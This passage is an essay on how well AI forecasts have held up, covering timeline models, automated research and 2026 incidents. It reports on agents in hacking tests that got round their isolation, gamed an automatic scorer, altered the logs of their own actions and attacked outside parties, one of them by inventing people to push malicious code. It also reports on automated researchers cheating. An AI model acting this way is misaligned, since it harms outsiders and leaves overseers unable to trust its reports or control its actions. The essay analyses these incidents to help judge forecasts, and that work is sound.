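One disputed grade concerned the scenario's prediction that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. Then Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The group listed this as a potential counterexample, and pointed to a footnote in the original scenario that excluded behaviour which users had deliberately prompted. The footnote predated the incident, so the group wasn't adding an exception to save the prediction. The case was still hard to grade because users had prompted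 Grok to some extent but hadn't caused all of its behaviour.

AI 2027's forecasts of technology are easier to test than its forecasts of harm. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that benchmarks and revenue get rigorous grades, while nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), had a similar weakness. Astral Codex Ten praises it highly and lists only a few errors. Two were events that happened sooner than he expected, American limits on chip exports and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy. The third was a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. A staged account has to get predictions of harm right, because its recommendations depend on which harm follows from which capability.

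### Criticism of the timeline model

Several of AI 2027's critics concentrated on the model behind its dates. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal objected to a version in which time horizons double ever faster, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take

10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

months. This never exceeds 10D, so the time horizon becomes infinite after a fixed period, whatever it was at the start. Suppose D is five months and the target is a 167-hour task, about a month's work. Starting from 15 minutes takes about 31 months. Starting from a quarter of that takes only three and a half months longer, compared with ten months longer if every doubling takes five months. Much of the forecast therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve, and present-day measurements matter less than readers might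 think.

A graph that the AI 2027 team shared also contained an error. METR's measured time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the actual model. The forecast could therefore look much too fast or almost exactly right, depending on which trajectory the data were compared with.

The team has accepted part of the criticism. Lifland distrusted the model enough to keep his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. The August update gives more weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers, partly because nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would mean AI could replace them.

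That measure has its own problem, because it changes when forecasters revise their view of the past. The first grading gave AI's contribution to research speed a pace of only 17%. One of AI 2027's authors explained in the newsletter Second Thoughts that most of the shortfall came from lowering the estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, not from slower growth since then.

A single bad assumption can also ruin an otherwise good model. According to the same LessWrong discussion, Ajeya Cotra predicted spending on AI and the price of computing power well in an earlier forecast, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to less than a fourfold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one.

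Benchmarks can't settle every dispute about dates, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that people with later dates for human-level AI may expect equally fast progress on benchmarks but think the scores are weaker evidence of real ability. Lifland and the founders of Mechanize differ crucially on this point. Both could predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree by years about when AI will replace researchers.

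Forecasts that directly rival AI 2027 are more useful. *My AI Predictions for 2027* publicly predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself. Events will soon favour one forecast over the other, but the wording leaves room for argument, because the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic might or might not count as meaningful self-improvement.

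Later forecasts from the AI 2027 team are also harder to score because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do slow it, a missed date will no longer count against the forecast.

### The incidents of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gave people a chance to compare claims about misalignment with events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during a hacking test found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

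Faults in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks. They looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also worked on altering the records of their own actions, and METR found successful alterations, all small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

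METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

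The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. The human reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

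AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it had to go beyond the intended task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI could not tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and warns that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

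Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The description fits well, because AISI thought its agents were trying to complete their assigned task, and neither investigation's account requires a secret long-term aim. The incidents still count as misalignment in the ordinary sense, because nobody intended the agents to deceive or attack outsiders. But they don't amount to a loss of control. AISI, for example, stopped its agents within about an hour of discovering what they were doing.

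These events count against any account that expected little dangerous misalignment before AI became far more capable than people. They are weaker evidence than the 6-to-1 example, partly because a defender of such an account can plausibly say that the models were already superhuman at hacking. It would also be a mistake to multiply the odds by six for each incident, because both came from hacking tests in which some tasks were or seemed impossible, and they may have had the same cause.

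They also do little to settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Barnett. Agents that cheat a scorer are doing what Barnett and colleagues expected, on a much larger scale, but they are also pursuing a goal by means their developers never intended, which Yudkowsky has long warned about.

### AI that does AI research

*The Checklist*, which Bowman published on 3 September 2024, depends on a different prediction, that AI systems will do much of the research needed to align their successors. Anthropic has since published considerable evidence on how much research its models do, but most of that evidence comes from the company.

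According to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. The article corrects a popular post that had mistaken the share of code for a share of engineers.

Having AI write most of the code doesn't make research several times faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become Anthropic's bottleneck. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of what it was, so the work goes about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the speed.

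In September Anthropic published a measure closer to what Bowman had in mind. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so an independent check would be valuable.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the autumn, METR estimated from outside the company that models were improving about twice as fast. The two estimates are broadly in line, though research pace and model improvement are different measures.

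METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Bowman's chapters are open to the same criticism. He expected faster AI research to be the main change transformative AI would bring, but that change has begun while people still direct most of the work.

The evidence on safety research is more mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI systems to reduce ten faults in language models, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to users trying to bypass safeguards. The systems proposed their own training methods and data. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the systems found a fix for all ten faults without making the models less capable. The best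 fixes also worked on tests the systems had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap in safety, compared with 20% for human researchers.

These results are good news for Bowman's plan, although they too come from Anthropic and concern faults that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether automation brings people closer to aligned AI in general. In a separate study, Anthropic concluded that automated research was already practical where researchers could grade the results, and that the main bottleneck was now designing the tests. Its automated researchers had also cheated in ways Anthropic hadn't anticipated.

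Work outside Anthropic is less encouraging. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of changes, written up in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The AI systems sometimes cheated blatantly when told to raise a score, and nobody could easily predict when they would cheat.

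*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect worse. If people reward AI systems for research that passes human review, the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Systems with the same training may also make the same errors, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. The argument concerns research that people have trouble judging, which Chen and colleagues mostly avoided by using established tests. Bowman's plan needs AI to succeed both at that kind of research and at the kind that established tests can measure.

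The plan also relied on Anthropic's scale of safety levels, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy that contained the scale. The new policy relies more on published risk reports. It drops a pledge to stop development when safeguards are inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

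Preparing to pause was Bowman's advice, not his prediction, so this doesn't refute his forecast, but it does make part of the advice harder to follow. He wanted a policy that would keep even a careless rival safe, or at least make its failures visible. A rival without a clear lead could adopt the new policy and keep going, though its published reports might still reveal the danger. The rewrite also makes the safety levels less reliable for marking the boundaries between stages in any forecast that refers to them.

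### Scoring the accounts of 2023 and 2024

There is now enough evidence to give provisional grades to three accounts: *Levels of AGI*, *Four Phases of AGI* and *The Checklist*.

| Account | Order | Problem | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Levels of AGI* (2023) | Probably wrong on misalignment, which became serious earlier than expected | Too vague to grade on misuse | None given |
| *Four Phases of AGI* (2024) | Not contradicted on loss of control, but some of its warning signs came a phase early | Partly right | Start of the human-level phase defensible; later dates still open |
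| *The Checklist* (2024) | Partly right, but AI-led research began before a clear move to transformative AI | Left open whether misuse or misalignment would lead | "This decade" still open |

Morris and colleagues listed misalignment as a risk of fully autonomous agents, which they expected to become workable only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Nobody has shown that the models in the July incidents matched the top 1% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, but OpenAI and AISI let them work largely unsupervised. The framework treats autonomy as the developer's choice, so the incidents don't refute it. They suggest, however, that its ordering of risks by capability poorly predicted when misalignment would become a risk.

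Their claim that the earlier risks come more from human actions can't be judged without a count of the harms from each cause. People also misused AI in 2026, and a few dramatic incidents can't establish which cause did more harm. AISI concluded only that harm may now come from agents exceeding their authority as well as from deliberate misuse.

Mukobi put a substantial risk of *losing control* in the moderately superhuman phase. People did not lose control in July, so the incidents don't contradict his order if we read it strictly. But he expected the danger to come from systems that were very good at manipulating people and exploiting security flaws, and agents attempted both in the phase he had tentatively labelled human-level. He could answer that these systems were already moderately superhuman in those skills. That answer wouldn't be ad hoc, because he had warned from the start that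 the phases were blurry and that skills would advance unevenly. It would still make the incidents weaker evidence, just as a higher q did in the example.

A reader of *Four Phases of AGI* had foreseen this difficulty. The reader wrote that "towards my house" is a clear direction from two miles away but means nothing to someone already indoors. Similarly, "human-level" is a useful term while AI is far below people, but much less useful once AI is ahead at some skills and behind at others. The reader suggested dividing cognition into skills such as memory, planning and creativity, which would also make a forecast easier to test.

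Bowman committed himself less to a prediction about which problem would lead, since he expected both misuse and misalignment to matter and wanted safeguards against both. The July incidents support that advice, but they equally support anyone else who advised preparing for both dangers. His boldest expectation, that AI can solve alignment for its successors, has not yet been tested.

One of his critics, the commenter under *The Checklist*, had proposed a more precise boundary, tying the strongest security to a fivefold gain in the productivity of AI research. METR's highest estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is threefold, so the company had probably not reached that point by the autumn of 2026. Neither side can easily explain away a numerical threshold later, although they could disagree about how to measure the gain.

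Amodei warned in his testimony that by mid-2026 models might be able to supply every missing step in making a biological weapon. The AI Futures Project noted that by early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both strengthened their classification of this risk, roughly as he had expected them to. Stronger precautions don't prove that a model could supply every step, and testing that would take experiments that few people would want to run in full.

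### What to state in advance

Other forecasters have adopted rules that would make staged accounts easier to grade. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) requires each forecast to name an event, a threshold and a deadline, and never edits the wording afterwards. It grades its own forecasts, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the ten made in 2025. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits, so staged accounts would also need a rule for scoring partial hits.

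Probabilities can make a forecast easier to check. For each of five categories, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives one task that its author thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with a 20% chance. If the forecasts were well judged, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Success at all ten would suggest that the author had been too cautious.

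*Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, found three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four undecided or too early to grade. It also specified what evidence would reverse each verdict.

A staged account that others can test should state:

- **The boundary:** which measurement marks it, at what value, for which AI systems, and who decides.
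- **The problem:** which events would count as examples of it, and which would not.
- **The probabilities:** how likely those events are before and after the boundary, and where a rival account would disagree.
- **The date:** a range, with any conditions, such as whether it assumes that governments do nothing to slow AI.
- **The consequence:** what result would lead the forecaster to withdraw the recommendation.
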